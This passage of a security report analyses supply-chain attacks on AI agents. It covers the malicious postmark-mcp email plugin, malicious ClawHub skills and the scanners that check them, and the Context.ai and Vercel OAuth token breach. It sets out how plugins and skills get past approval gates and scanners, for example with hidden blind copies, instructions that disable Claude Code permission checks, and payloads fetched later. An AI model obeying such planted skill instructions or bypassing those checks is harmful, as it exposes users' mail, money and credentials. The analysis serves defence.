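She would need about 30,000 test payments without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is that low, and would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. Follow-up tests by So and colleagues produced no misuse in 720 runs with the owner named in the sentence. If the runs were independent, they would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% under the same conditions. An average is also less informative when there is an attacker, who can look for wording that works and reuse it.

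The model's error rate matters much less when code enforces the boundary, for example by giving a session only one client's credential. This boundary can also fail, as the memory services show, and it may then fail for every user at once. But an engineer can inspect the code, reproduce the fault and fix it, and a new model or a cleverly worded email won't bring the fault back.

Some decisions have no boundary of this kind. If the bakery has two owners, one might tell the agent to pay a supplier while the other tells it to wait. Both are entitled to use the account, so the credential is correct either way. They could agree on a rule that code can enforce, such as requiring both to approve payments above $1,000. Below that amount, the agent would still have to interpret their instructions, and a better model would make fewer mistakes.

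## postmark-mcp: an email plugin that copied every message

The model made the errors in those experiments, but a plugin can do harm even if the model makes none and the agent has only one owner. In September 2025, an email plugin called postmark-mcp began sending its publisher blind copies of messages that agents sent through it.

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send mail from a Postmark account. Users installed it by downloading the code from GitHub, according to the instructions reproduced on Glama's directory page, *Postmark MCP Server*. ActiveCampaign had not published the server on npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers share packages. On 15 September, someone with the npm account "phanpak" published Postmark's code there under the same name.

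Koi, a security company, found that the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing mail to an address at giftshop.club. When Koi asked the publisher for an explanation, he gave none but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept running. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

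The best evidence is the code itself, which Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces in full for version 1.0.18. Only one of the plugin's two sending tools contained the extra line, so messages built from a saved template were not copied, contrary to Koi's claim that the plugin copied every email. By Snyk's timeline, the plugin became malicious after two days, whereas Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months first.

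Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had never published its server on npm before the incident. It told users to remove the plugin, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. It also said its own service remained secure, which seems to be true. The service did deliver the copies, because each request came with a customer's valid token.

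### How many people it affected

Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated the damage from that figure. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 20% = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi called this a guess, but ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* gives the range without the assumptions behind it.

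The weakest step is inferring the number of users from downloads. npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every time it serves a package file, including to build servers, mirrors and robots that download everything for analysis. For *Download pumping* (2026), Tenable published test packages that nobody had a reason to install, and each new version drew roughly 100 to 150 downloads from automated systems.

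The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of postmark-mcp. The version numbers run from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, so there were at most 19 releases. At Tenable's lower rate of 100 automatic downloads per release, 19 releases would produce 1,900, more than the reported total. Automatic downloads may have been less frequent in 2025 than in 2026, and some people probably did install the plugin. The figures are consistent with anything from a handful of users to a few hundred.

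Other evidence also suggests a small number. The genuine project on GitHub had two stars, and Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs, another security company, thought the attack might have been only a test. Koi, Snyk and Postmark named no victims. So the case is weak evidence about the scale of such attacks, but the code shows clearly how one works.

### From the approved call to the delivered email

Suppose the bakery's owner has installed version 1.0.16 and asks her assistant to email the March payroll to her accountant, who has a new address.

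1. The model requests the `sendEmail` tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and the text. The tool accepts eight arguments, none of them for blind copies, so the model could not have proposed one.
2. The gate holds the request because the address is new, and shows the owner the recipient and the text. She approves.
3. The agent framework passes the call to the plugin. The plugin's code builds a second request, addressed to Postmark. It contains the recipient and text from the first, the bakery's access token, and the publisher's address as a blind copy.
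4. Postmark checks the token and delivers the email to both addresses. The accountant's copy doesn't show the other recipient.
5. The plugin returns a success message with the recipient, the subject and an ID number. The model tells the owner that the email has gone. The plugin's own log also leaves out the blind copy.

The owner approved one request and Postmark carried out another. If *c* is the call she approved and *f* is the plugin's code, then Postmark receives *f*(*c*), and nothing in the system checks that

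recipients(*f*(*c*)) = recipients(*c*)

This held up to version 1.0.15 because the plugin's code did what it claimed to do. Version 1.0.16 changed *f* but not *c*, so a gate that had correctly passed the call before the update had no basis for blocking it afterward. A more capable model or a more careful owner would not have helped, because neither receives *f*(*c*).

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data leaks. This can help users catch a wrong recipient that the model proposed because of injected text, but not one that the plugin adds afterwards. Postmark's current official server has an argument for blind copies, so a gate can now display any that the model proposes, but a dishonest plugin would add its own without using that argument.

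A payment plugin could alter payments in the same way. Suppose the model proposes paying the flour mill $400 and the owner approves. The plugin could put a different account number in the request it sends to the bank. The bank would receive a valid credential and pay, and the plugin would report that it had paid the mill $400. The plugin could also change the amount. The bakery's gate asks the owner about payments above $100, but it checks the amount in the model's call to the plugin, so a malicious plugin could turn a $90 payment that needs no approval into one for $9,000. Only a limit at the bank or on the credential would apply to the sum that leaves the account.

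The bakery would probably notice the payment fraud sooner, because the mill would complain that it hadn't been paid and the bank statement would show where the money went. A blind copy takes nothing from the sender or the recipient, so a thief can keep collecting mail until someone reads the provider's logs. Someone who controls a payment plugin has more reason to wait for one large payment.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

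An operator who *pins* a plugin names the exact version to run, so new releases don't install automatically. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 or earlier would have been safe from the added line. But *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes running the latest version as common practice, and the installation instructions for Postmark's official server still don't specify a version.

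But pinning protects only people who installed a clean version first. The newest version on npm was clean for about two days and malicious for about eight, so most people who found the package in that time would have pinned a malicious version.

Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before accepting any new package or version, because security companies usually find malicious ones within a couple of days. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September and Snyk published its warning on the 25th, so a four-day wait would have ended with the package still available and no public warning. A two-week wait would have worked, but an operator who always waits two weeks also gets urgent security fixes two weeks late. Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime, which is less likely for an obscure plugin.

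### Signed publishers

A digital signature can prove which account published a package and that nobody has altered it since. A signature alone would not have exposed this attack, because phanpak published both the clean and malicious versions and could have signed them all.

Checking that the publisher was Postmark would have stopped the plugin at installation, but this was hard to do because Postmark had nothing on npm. A user who searched there for the official package would have found only the impostor. The package's name was not much help either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) grouped MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 80.6% of the 408 groups, the packages had different developers. Postmark now publishes its server under the prefix @activecampaign, which makes the publisher much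 easier to recognise.

Knowing the publisher would not protect users from a malicious update released under that publisher's name. If an attacker took over ActiveCampaign's npm account, the update would have the correct prefix. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists stolen maintainer accounts and updates that add a backdoor while the software keeps working as before. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* describes the 2026 compromises of two established packages, Axios and LiteLLM.

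### Review of updates

The backdoor was one line with a stranger's email address written out in full, and Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. A person comparing the two could have caught it in a few minutes.

Someone has to check the code of every new version, and the publisher released up to 19 versions in three days. The package also relied on five other packages, whose code ran with the same access. An accountant with twenty plugins would have to hire someone to do the checking, or use software. Koi says that its automated system flagged the change in 1.0.16 and that its researchers then read the code, which suggests that software can do the first check. However, Koi sells the system and has published no figures for how many such changes it misses.

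Software that inspects only what the model can read would have missed the added line, because it was in the program code, not the tool's description. An attacker who expected a review could also hide the line better, for example by having the plugin fetch the address from a website while running, or copy only messages that contain the word "invoice".

### Outbound network limits

Snyk advised companies to block giftshop.club on their networks. This is a sensible general precaution, but the code in Snyk's report shows that it would not have stopped the copying. The plugin sent its request only to Postmark, and Postmark's servers, which are outside the customer's network, delivered the copy to giftshop.club. Even a rule that let the plugin connect only to Postmark would have let every copied email through.

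Isolating the plugin in its own compartment would not have stopped the copying either, because the plugin used only the access that an email plugin needs. A network limit does stop a cruder attack, in which the plugin sends the text straight to the attacker's server, but an attacker would avoid that route if the plugin can still reach the mail provider.

### A gate at the mail provider

Postmark received the full list of recipients, including the blind-copied address. A gate there could have checked the outgoing email, whichever plugin had built it.

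The provider could run this gate by holding the message and showing the owner all its recipients on the provider's own website. Stripe's approvals for agent payments work in a similar way. The owner would have to answer a second prompt and still notice the extra address. A confirmation from the plugin would not be an adequate substitute. The current version of the Model Context Protocol lets a tool pause mid-call to ask the user a question, but a dishonest plugin could omit the blind copy from the question or not ask it.

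The operator could instead run the check in a proxy between the plugin and the provider. The first gate would save the recipients the owner approved, and the proxy would reject any request with different recipients. This would enforce the missing condition without a second approval prompt. The proxy has to hold the Postmark token, as Anthropic recommends for credentials generally. In postmark-mcp, the token was in the plugin's environment, and a plugin with both the token and an open network connection can bypass the proxy.

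Pinning an early version or checking the publisher could have kept the malicious code from being installed. But of the five remedies, only the proxy would have stopped the copying once that code was running and nobody had recognised it as malicious. It also takes the most work, because it must read each provider's request format, and someone has to maintain that code for every service the agent uses. The effort seems clearly worthwhile for payments, where the proxy only has to compare the paying account, the receiving account and the amount. This reasoning is based on the proxy's design, and nobody appears to have tested it against a malicious plugin.

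Emails are harder because the plugin can also change the text. Suppose the bakery emails an invoice to a café, and the plugin replaces the bakery's account number with the attacker's. The recipient is correct, so a check on recipients passes, and the café pays the attacker. To catch this, the proxy would have to compare the whole message with the approved one. It would then also block harmless changes, such as an added footer, unless someone had written an exception for them.

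For an operator who can't build any of this, the simplest protection is to compare the provider's records with what the agent was supposed to send. Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs, where the giftshop.club address would appear. The operator should read those logs on the provider's website, since a malicious plugin could filter what it returns to the agent. A daily check could have ended the copying a week before the public warning, though the first day's mail would still have been copied.

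## ClawHub: how many third-party skills are malicious, and what scanning catches

The postmark-mcp case shows what one malicious plugin can do, but not how likely an operator is to install one. Much of the evidence on that likelihood comes from ClawHub, the public registry where OpenClaw users find skills. Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious in ClawHub and similar registries range from under 0.2% to nearly 50%, mainly because the studies counted different things.

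ClawHub has also grown quickly. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, which sells security scanners, found 3,984 skills in a record of everything ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February 2026 (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). On 31 May, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA counted 67,453 public skills (*ClawHub Security Signals*). NVIDIA makes one of the scanners they studied.

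### From upload to installed skill

A publisher signs in to ClawHub with a GitHub account and uploads a skill or links to its source. ClawHub stores the files itself. Two other registries, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly point to files on GitHub. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could have taken over, gaining control of 121 skills listed on those two registries, one of which had 2,032 downloads.

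ClawHub now scans skills before listing them. According to Koc and colleagues, three scanners examine each skill, and a language model then labels it clean, suspicious or malicious based on their results and information about the skill's origin. The maintainers have also proposed signing skills, but had not implemented this by the end of May.

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe how an agent uses a skill:

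1. When a session starts, the agent reads the short description at the top of SKILL.md.
2. When a user's request matches that description, the agent loads the rest of the instructions.
3. The agent runs any code that the instructions call for.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill usually gives it all the user's privileges, with little or no confirmation. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software typically passes SKILL.md to the model as a message from the user, so a stranger's instructions carry the same authority as the owner's.

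A skill can therefore get around a gate in two ways. Its scripts, like any plugin's code, can act without making a tool call, and its instructions can change which calls the model makes. Liu and colleagues found an email skill with instructions to blind-copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. The effect is the same as with postmark-mcp, but here the model includes the extra recipient in its proposed call, so a reviewer could spot it if the gate displays every recipient.

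Other skills interfered with the checks. One turned off the permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another used Claude Code's hooks, where a developer can also put a gate, to send tool call results to an outside server. The gate's settings therefore need the same protection as the hotel agents' scope, because the gate offers little security if a skill can edit them.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

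In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. Koi, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, reported on them under the name ClawHavoc. Koc and colleagues say that Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 to be malicious, then raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. Guo and colleagues cite the security team Antiy CERT, which attributed 1,184 malicious skills to one coordinated campaign.

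Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, using old versions of the files for skills the registry had already removed. In 607 of them (86%), the skill offered something ordinary, such as access to Google Workspace, but its instructions required a helper program to be installed first. The agent or the user then downloaded and ran the helper, which contained the harmful code. The skill itself could look harmless because it contained little more than an installation step, which many legitimate skills also have.

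Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 skills, and 247 of the skills targeted cryptocurrency. The attackers may have chosen ClawHub partly because its users give agents access to money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 8.7% of ClawHub skills had direct access to bank accounts, payment systems or trading platforms. Their list of malicious skills includes a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. A gate on the agent's payment tool would not have protected people who installed such malware, because a thief with the keys to a wallet can spend from it without the agent.

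### What each study counted

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills that Koi judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Skills with a critical scanner finding | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | Skills confirmed by running them and reading the code | 157 (0.16%) |
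| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub in March 2026 | Skills that the registry's scanning flagged | 46.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Skills that the registry labelled suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) |
| Koc and colleagues | The same 67,453 | Skills that the registry labelled malicious | 206 (0.3%) |

Snyk's 13.4% is the share of skills with at least one critical finding, which is a reason to examine a skill but doesn't prove that it is malicious. Three detectors produce critical findings: one for hidden or deceptive instructions, one for malicious code and one for suspicious downloads. The download detector fired most often, on 10.9% of ClawHub skills, and it can fire just because a skill downloads a file from an unfamiliar GitHub user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. The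 true number was probably higher than 76, but it could still have been well below the 534 skills with critical findings.

Koi's count is more than four times Snyk's confirmed count, although both companies examined ClawHub early in its growth. Koi may have reviewed more of the suspicious skills, used a broader definition of malicious, or both. Both companies sell protection against malicious plugins, which gives them a reason to publish alarming totals. But Guo and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, had two researchers review each of their 703 skills, so ClawHub clearly had hundreds of malicious skills at some point.

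Liu and colleagues used the strictest test. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills on GitHub without vetting them. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a container with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its files and network connections. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those independently and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it so, and 157 met that standard. The team reported all 157, and the registries removed them.

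Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test missed code that waits longer or needs a particular trigger. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, about 78 more skills are malicious, and the rate rises from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that had not fired. If all of those were malicious, the rate would be about 4%, but the paper doesn't establish how many would have done harm. The registries were also different from ClawHub, so the low rate doesn't contradict Koi's.

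### Re-examining the flags

Holzbauer and colleagues doubted the high flag rates. They assembled 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its own skills, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Differences between the scanners, rather than between the skills, seem to account for much of the gap, since Cisco's open-source scanner flagged 16.7% of the ClawHub skills and 14.0% of those it checked from Skills.sh.

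The team then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of their GitHub repositories. A language model compared each skill's purpose with the repository's documentation and code. Of 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that looked malicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign.

The 0.52% is a share of flagged pairings, not of all skills, and it includes nothing from ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding repository to compare them with. So the study doesn't show how many of ClawHub's flags were false. The method may also miss malicious skills, because an attacker can write documentation that matches the skill or copy an honest project and change a few lines. Liu and colleagues found a malicious copy of a presentation skill with text 98.3% identical to the original. Still, the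 result suggests that outside ClawHub, scanners were mostly flagging ordinary software.

### The chance of a bad skill among twenty

The accountant in the earlier example installed twenty plugins. Suppose they are all skills, she picks them at random, and each has the same probability *p* of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* skills is malicious is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

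With *n* = 20, the different estimates of *p* give:

| Estimate of *p* | Chance of at least one malicious skill |
|---|---|
| 157 / 98,380 | About 3% |
| 206 / 67,453 | About 6% |
| 76 / 3,984 | About 32% |
| 341 / 2,857 | About 92% |

Independence is a poor assumption because malicious skills come in batches. One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, each imitating a different brand. Someone who installs several skills from the same publisher is likely to get either all harmless skills or several malicious ones. For a given *p*, the chance of at least one malicious skill is therefore lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all twenty come from one publisher whose skills are either all harmless or all malicious, the chance is *p*.

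The chance that at least one of the twenty skills is malicious must lie between *p* and 20*p* (capped at 100%), regardless of how the skills depend on each other. For the lowest estimate, that range is 0.16% to 3.2%. The formula's answer of 3% is already near the top, so dependence could raise it only slightly. For Koi's estimate, the range is 12% to 100%, so the 92% figure relies heavily on the assumption that the skills are independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of malicious skills, which is about 2.4 out of twenty at Koi's rate. If it makes sets with any malicious skills less common, those sets must contain more of them on average.

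People also don't choose skills at random, which can raise or lower the chance of installing a malicious one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues got no critical findings from the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, so an operator who installs only well-known skills probably faces less risk than the formula gives. But they warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Someone looking for a cryptocurrency skill on ClawHub in February probably faced a higher risk than average, because so many of the malicious skills were in that category.

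The formula is too optimistic for two more reasons. Every estimate of *p* counts only the malicious skills that somebody found, and a skill can turn malicious in an update, as postmark-mcp did. An operator who keeps twenty skills for a year depends on every release of those skills in that time being safe.

When an agent serves several clients, the harm also depends on how many of them one bad skill can reach. A separate OpenClaw gateway for each client limits a bad skill to the client whose gateway runs it. But if the accountant copies the same twenty skills to all ten gateways, one bad skill reaches every client. She could reduce this risk by installing on each gateway only the skills its client needs.

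### Three scanners with different answers

ClawHub uses three scanners that look for different things. VirusTotal, a Google service, checks files with many antivirus programs. A static analyser searches the code and text for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

On 31 May, VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the 67,453 skills, the static analyser 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. All three flagged the same 468 skills (0.69%) and none flagged another 47.2%, so they agreed on about 48% of skills. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

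If the scanners had flagged skills at random at these rates, all three would have agreed on about 167. The actual overlap is nearly three times that, so their judgements are weakly related. Holzbauer and colleagues, who don't make any of the registries' scanners, found a similar pattern on Skills.sh. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had checked, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 and all five flagged 33.

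Counting flags alone doesn't give a registry a usable rule for blocking skills. If ClawHub blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would lose 52.8% of its skills. If it blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would lose 0.69% but let through most of the 206 skills it labels malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them.

That last figure is almost no evidence of how well SkillSpector recognises malicious skills, because SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 skills and flagged all 14. Koc and colleagues nevertheless interpret the figure as a sign that SkillSpector and VirusTotal, which flagged 150 of the 206, detect different kinds of threat.

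The suspicious label covers much more than dishonest software. One of OpenClaw's maintainers published a skill for controlling a Roku TV, and ClawHub labelled it suspicious because it didn't fully disclose how it could receive commands. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum risk score, but ClawHub labelled it clean because it openly described what it did. A skill that pays bills would probably get a high risk score too, even if its developer were honest. The operator still has to decide whether the skill needs that much access to do its job.

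All these labels come from ClawHub's language model, and nobody has published a human check of them. The numbers can also change quickly. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. At the end of May, the figure was 8.0% of the skills with a result. The registry had grown, and the scanner or the way of recording its results may also have changed.

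### Catching known malicious skills

Guo and colleagues built a labelled set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills to measure how many malicious skills scanners catch. The malicious set includes the 703 real skills from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214 to cover many kinds of attack. An agent ran each generated skill in an isolated environment, and the team kept those that produced evidence of the intended attack. For attacks made only of instructions, the team also kept skills whose attack the agent recognised and refused.

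They tested nine scanners in twelve configurations. The table gives results for five.

| Scanner | Caught, of all 3,944 malicious skills | Caught, of the 703 real ones | Wrongly flagged, of 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
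| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

The 92% for Sentry follows from its results on the four commonest types of real attack.

VirusTotal did far better on the real skills because most of them delivered malware, which antivirus programs are made to recognise. It caught 99.3% of those but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly. The test may also overstate VirusTotal's accuracy for two reasons. Guo and colleagues found the real skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had probably had time to add them to their databases. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it was unlikely to flag many of them.

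Snyk's own test results looked much better than the 28.7% here. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that their critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the malicious skills they had confirmed, with no false alarms on the 100 popular skills. But Snyk's scanner had already flagged those malicious skills, so the test couldn't show what the scanner had missed.

Scanners generally did worse when the attack was only in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions. Sentry caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, though false alarms were a weakness. That result conflicts with the abstract of *MalSkillBench*, which says that even the best scanner's performance drops sharply on instruction attacks.

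Those false alarms matter because most skills are harmless. Sentry flagged 23% of the harmless skills, so it would flag four or five of the accountant's twenty even if all were harmless. If 1.9% of a registry is malicious, as in Snyk's confirmed count, then out of 1,000 skills Sentry would flag nearly all of the 19 malicious ones and about 230 harmless ones. Roughly one flag in 13 would be right. Operators who find that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them.

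Even an imperfect scanner can reduce the risk considerably. If VirusTotal had screened the 2,857 skills in Koi's audit and caught 87.9% of the malicious ones, about 41 of the 341 would have remained. The chance of at least one malicious skill among twenty would then fall from 92% to about 28%, under the same assumptions as before. This estimate is optimistic because the malware would have been new to the scanner.

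### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some attacks use the same commands as legitimate software. Chen and colleagues' scanner in *SkillsMetric* looks for dangerous patterns, unusual data and suspicious flows of passwords to the network. In tests on 266 malicious skills that the researchers made themselves, it caught 93% of those that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed files or blocked access to them. Code that deletes a folder looks the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted. Malicious payments are hard to detect for the same reason, because a call that pays a thief may differ from one that pays a supplier only in the account number.

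The scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 public skills based on their instruction files. Most of the top-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, which need to contain dangerous-looking commands. The researchers did not scan the accompanying scripts, where they expect most malicious code to be.

An attacker can also evade the scanner by hiding the harmful part of a skill, delaying it or fetching it after installation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could change later. One skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, regularly downloaded new instructions for itself. The researchers did not accuse Moltbook of an attack, but whoever controlled its website could have sent new instructions to every agent with the skill. A scan on the day of publication would miss any instructions added later.

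Users can remain exposed even after a malicious skill is found. Eight of the 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when it published its report. A directory that reviews plugins before listing them, as Anthropic's does, avoids some of this delay but takes more work to run.

The agent's model can sometimes act as a last check. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in an isolated environment that contained fake credentials. A marker in those credentials leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different sets of attacks. Claude often detected a threat but still carried out part of the task.

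### Credentials that careless skills leak

Even a skill that no attacker wrote can expose a password. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP registry (skillsmp.com) in February 2026. They searched the code and instructions for credentials, ran suspicious skills with fake credentials, and had three people classify the results. They found problems in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 437 were due to careless developers and 83 were malicious.

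Debugging messages were the most common mistake in the careless skills, making up 73.5% of the issues. A developer may have a program print an access token to the screen to check that a login works. This often does little harm in ordinary software on the developer's own computer, but an agent framework captures whatever a script prints and returns it to the model. The token is then part of the conversation, and a user can get it by asking the agent.

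This is a particular problem for agents that serve several people. If the bakery's accounting token appears in a shared conversation or memory, the garage's owner may get it by innocently asking why yesterday's report failed. She could then use the token without going through the agent or its gate. An outsider could also get the token by injecting instructions through an email.

Another 107 skills contained a credential written into their files. These credentials usually belong to the developer, who bears the first loss, but an attacker may also be able to use them to reach a service that the skill's users depend on. Deleting a credential from the original project may not be enough, because Chen and colleagues found that deleted credentials were still present in more than 50 independent copies. The developer has to cancel the credential at the service that issued it. Many exposed credentials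 may already be useless, though. When Holzbauer and colleagues tested the ones they found in their 238,180 skills, only 12 still worked.

On SkillsMP, careless skills were about five times as common as malicious ones in the same sample. If the accountant picked twenty skills at random, and careless skills were independent of each other, she would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one careless skill. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for malicious skills, although copied code can spread the same mistake. A careless skill may leak only when a user runs the faulty part, so not every one she installed would expose something.

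Scanners can find some of these mistakes, but 76.3% of the cases required reading the instructions and the code together. An operator can keep the most valuable credentials, such as bank tokens, in a proxy, as Anthropic recommends. Skills then never receive those credentials and can't print them, even if the mistakes go undetected.

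## Context.ai and Vercel: one supplier holding access to many customers

A proxy can keep tokens away from plugins that run on the operator's own machine. But many plugins connect to an online service, whose supplier stores its customers' OAuth tokens so that it can act on their accounts. One break-in at the supplier can expose many customers. In spring 2026, someone broke into Context.ai, a small company that offered AI agents for office work, and used a stolen token to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but one of its employees had signed up.

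### From one sign-up to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), people could sign up on their own and use agents to make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. They could also let the agents act in their other applications. The two companies' statements give most of the attack, in this order:

1. In March 2026, an intruder got into Context.ai's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud service. Context.ai stopped the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer, and shut the environment down. It did not yet know that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens.
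2. The intruder used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and accounts for companies. The token existed because a Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when asked for permissions.
3. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over that employee's Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' *environment variables*. These are named settings, often passwords or keys, that a hosted application reads when it runs. The attacker got only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

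Context.ai learned about the tokens from Vercel, and both companies published statements on 19 April, about a month after the intrusion. Shutting down the environment could not cancel tokens already copied from it, because Google accepts a token until it expires or is revoked.

CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that each company put some of the blame on the other. Context.ai said Vercel's Workspace settings appeared to let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both could be right, since the attack required someone to steal a token that had broad permissions.

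The account of how the breach began comes from Hudson Rock, a security firm that sells data about stolen credentials. Its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) describes password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee had searched for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock had no record of any other infection at Context.ai and considered it highly probable that this one let the attacker in. The inference is reasonable, but Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls it unconfirmed. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists it as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, although Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention an infected employee.

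Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the employee's account into systems that could read customers' variables. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used a shared company login, passwords found in email or documents, or some other tool connected to the account.

Vercel said a limited subset of customers was affected and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, but gave no total. It also warned that the attack on Context.ai's Google connection might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and seemed to be spreading malware to find keys (TechRadar, *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*, 2026).

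### Encrypted, but readable

In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, Rauch says Vercel encrypts all customer variables in storage. Trend Micro says Vercel left the non-sensitive ones unencrypted, which contradicts both Rauch and Vercel's account of the attacker decrypting them. Either way, encryption in storage mainly protects against someone who copies the disk and does little against someone who has gained access to a system that decrypts values on request.

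Vercel stores variables marked sensitive so that users can't read the values back. Vercel had found no evidence that the attacker read any of these values, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026). But Trend Micro reports that the setting was off by default, so a developer had to turn it on for each secret. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

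Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, and says these may include a Stripe key or a Postmark token. So a business whose agent ran on Vercel could have had its payment and email keys exposed without having heard of Context.ai. One Vercel customer said OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, about a leaked key that he kept only in Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show when Vercel knew about the breach.

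After changing their keys, customers also had to redeploy their applications, because a copy already running on Vercel keeps using the old value. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project would not cancel the keys it contained.

### No tool call to check

The thief had the token, so he could send requests directly to Google without using an agent, and there was no tool call for a gate to check.

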